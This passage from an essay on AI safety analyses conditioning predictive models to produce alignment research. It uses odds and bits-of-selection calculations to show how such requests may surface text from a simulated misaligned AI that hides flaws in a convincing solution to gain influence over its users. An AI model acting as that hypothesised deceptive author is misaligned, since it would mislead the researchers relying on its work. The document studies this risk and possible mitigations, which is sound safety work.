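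One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than unrestricted optimizers, not safer than plain imitation. The reader also expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than whether the training distribution is safe. The contamination floor supports that expectation, since a model with e = 10^-4 can lose its guarantee after 13.3 bits of selection even if people almost never act catastrophically.

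### Asking for a text is not asking for a fact

A prompt specifies only what a text looks like. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, prompted GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It wrote that there is no single solution. When they labelled the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organization, it wrote that the report presented a full solution. The label selected for documents that claim success, which are far more common than documents that achieve it.

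Later dates have a similar problem. The researchers found that GPT-3.5 usually wrote as if from its own present, even when they asked for text from the future. A related model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. These models are old, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model to predict ahead by showing it text in chronological order. An imitation of the future that contains nothing new is fairly safe, but a genuine prediction might not be.

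### Who wrote the solution?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that as AI improves, asking for excellent work increasingly means asking for work by an AI. They give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, which was almost certainly between people if it was recorded in 1990 but almost certainly came from a computer if it was recorded in 2022.

Many AI authors would be harmless, but a misaligned one might publish a solution with a hidden flaw to gain influence over whoever used it. This can be a problem even if the predicting model is not superintelligent and its training data contains no text by such an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries their best to do what a malign superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust even though they are only human.

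Suppose the model gives a probability of 10^-6 to a human-written solution and 10^-4 to a convincing one by a misaligned AI. (Both numbers are invented.) If the operators ask for a convincing solution, the odds are:

AI author : human author = 10^-4 : 10^-6 = 100 : 1

The model returns the human solution about 1% of the time. Sampling again or setting a stricter test doesn't help if the AI's text can pass any test that the human solution can.

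*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), by James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger, gives the general rule. Let x be the probability that a condition comes about without an AI's interference. Suppose that a manipulative AI, if one exists in the predicted world, can satisfy any condition. Imposing the condition then multiplies the odds that such an AI exists by 1/x. The table applies this rule to an initial probability of 10^-4.

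| Probability of the condition without an AI | Bits | Chance that a misaligned AI is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 26.6 | 99.99% |

These limits match the contamination floor for e = 10^-4, where 6.6 bits are available at a 1% risk. The initial probability is the model's own estimate, which the operators may not know. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that conditions on the future can't reduce the chance that such an AI already exists, because it could fake whatever the operators ask for.

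The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the AI can satisfy any condition, as Jermyn noted in a later comment on Lucassen and Hubinger's post. If the AI had only a 1% chance of producing a convincing solution, its solution would have a probability of 10^-6 instead of 10^-4, and the human one would come up half the time.

Whether a 1% chance of a genuine solution is worth taking depends on the alternative. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares it with doing the research directly, which in this example would succeed one time in a million, making the simulation 10,000 times more likely to succeed. But the post is about solving alignment before a dangerous AI arrives, so it treats ordinary failure as a disaster too. Someone looking for a stronger alloy loses little by failing, and should not accept a 99% chance of advice from a simulated hostile AI.

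### Why predicted research may supply only a few bits

In 2022, Wentworth made a related argument about asking a model for alignment research from the future. To be useful, the model has to predict work that nobody has done yet, which takes it beyond its training data. But if it predicts too well and an AI takeover is likely, it will predict a world that an AI controls. A post supposedly by a human researcher in 2050 would then be the work of an AI imitating that researcher.

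If a model gives humanity a 1 in 32 chance of avoiding a takeover, selecting the worlds that avoid it takes five bits. If the chance were one in a million, it would take 20 bits, and most of the selected worlds would have avoided takeover because of an event about as unlikely, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Few of those worlds would have researchers working quietly for decades. Wentworth concluded that imitation can safely supply only a limited number of bits, so it helps mainly when people are already close to a solution.

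He still rated it the best of the simple proposals for solving alignment, because the simulated researchers should do about as well as the real ones and could work faster. He advised asking for research from the near future and reading it before going further.

The argument is most convincing for alignment, because failing to solve alignment creates the misaligned AIs that could write a deceptive solution. A cancer treatment written by an AI in the predicted future might well come from a safe AI, in which case asking for one doesn't carry this risk. The risk depends on the probability-weighted share of convincing solutions that come from misaligned AIs. The rarity of human breakthroughs raises that share only if misaligned AIs are a serious alternative source.

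### When an improbable condition is harmless

One reply to Wentworth distinguishes how unlikely a condition is from how much optimization it requires. For example, a prompt could specify rain or sunshine for each of twenty days. If both are equally likely every day, the sequence has a probability of about one in a million, but no one has to achieve anything remarkable for it to happen.

The odds explain why. A condition changes them by the following factor:

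P(condition if there is a misaligned AI) / P(condition if there is not)

An AI would have no particular reason to arrange that weather, so the factor is about 1 and the 20 bits do no harm. A convincing solution to a hard problem is different, because an AI could produce one deliberately.

Another commenter gives the example of ten coins on a table, all showing heads, which would happen by chance once in 1,024 times. If there was a 1% chance that somebody had arranged the coins, and anyone arranging them would choose all heads, seeing ten heads raises that chance to about 91%. A particular irregular sequence of heads and tails is just as improbable by chance, but it gives no such reason to suspect that somebody arranged the coins. So log2(1/P(C)) is an upper limit on how much of the safety budget a condition C can use up, and the actual amount may be close to zero.

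### Conditions that make a rival author less likely

Operators can also choose conditions that reduce the chance of an AI author. In *conditioning generative models with restrictions*, Jermyn suggests conditioning on a US ban on exporting designs for machine-learning chips. Such a ban is plausible and would delay dangerous AI by a few years while manufacturers built new factories. Hubinger and colleagues consider more drastic events, including a solar flare or a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive.

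To estimate how much this might help, suppose the earlier 10^-4 consists of a 10^-6 probability that a misaligned AI already exists, with the rest being the probability that somebody builds one during the predicted period. Suppose also that a chip ban has a 5% chance of happening naturally and would cut the chance of a new misaligned AI to 10^-6. An existing AI could fake the ban, so conditioning on the ban multiplies the odds that such an AI exists by 20, to 2 × 10^-5. The two probabilities now total 2.1 × 10^-5, and a request for a convincing solution returns the human one about 5% of the time, up from 1%.

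If the ban had a 50% probability, the human share would be about 25%. A mild condition is therefore better than a drastic one with the same effect on AI development. Jermyn also stresses that operators should make AI unlikely before they ask for surprising changes in society, because otherwise a hidden AI may be the best explanation of those changes.

An earlier post, *Conditioning Generative Models*, describes a more elaborate world, in which humanity bans machine-learning research in 2000 and spends 2% of its income on alignment for two thousand years. A commenter objected that when a future is very unlikely given the present as we know it, more of its probability tends to come from other, possibly dangerous, pasts. Jermyn asked why an AI should be more likely than people to cause a strange history. The answer depends on the condition, as it does for the coins and the weather.

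Developers could instead train a model only on text from before advanced AI existed, which would lower the initial probability that an AI is already present. Hubinger and colleagues note that this would leave the model with less data and limit what operators could ask. They also consider removing all AI-written text from the training data. But a little missed text could teach the model that AI authors are possible, and a misaligned AI could get people to write text that served its goals.

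### Many researchers from the present

The remaining reply is to avoid improbable requests. Jermyn suggests predicting five years of ordinary alignment research many times, with different topics in each run, and asking the simulated researchers what they wish they had done differently. Every run stays close to the present, so none needs a remarkable explanation.

This suits problems that divide into many independent parts. A problem that needs fifty years of consecutive work is harder, because a fifty-year prediction leaves more time for a dangerous AI to appear. Operators might try to chain ten five-year runs by telling each new simulation that the previous results already exist, but five years of research appearing overnight would suggest that an AI was involved.

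Parallel runs also accumulate risk. If each run independently has a 10^-4 chance of containing a deceptive AI, then by Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning, operators can make about 10,000 runs before they should expect to encounter one. Picking the best of 10,000 runs applies up to 13.3 bits of selection, the same limit as before. To keep the chance of encountering a deceptive AI at 1%, the operators could make only about 100 runs. The risk accumulates less if the runs share a source of uncertainty. For example, the model may already encode whether such AIs are likely, in which case either nearly all the runs are safe or nearly all are dangerous.

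One commenter on Wentworth's argument proposed getting more consecutive work by simulating a researcher who repeatedly wakes up on the same day, with no memory of earlier rounds but with written notes from all of them. Decades of work could accumulate without the outside world reaching a date when a misaligned AI is likely. Occasionally consulting the real researcher could also provide a check on the simulation's predictions.

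If the simulation is accurate, the simulated researchers can make a discovery the way a scientific field does, by keeping each useful result and building on it, so the machine needs to do much less selection. But small errors in the imitation have many chances to matter. A thousand researchers who each work for ten simulated years, at 250 days a year, produce 2.5 million days of work. If the imitation produces something non-human only once in a million days, the operators should still expect two or three such days, and later researchers may build on the results.
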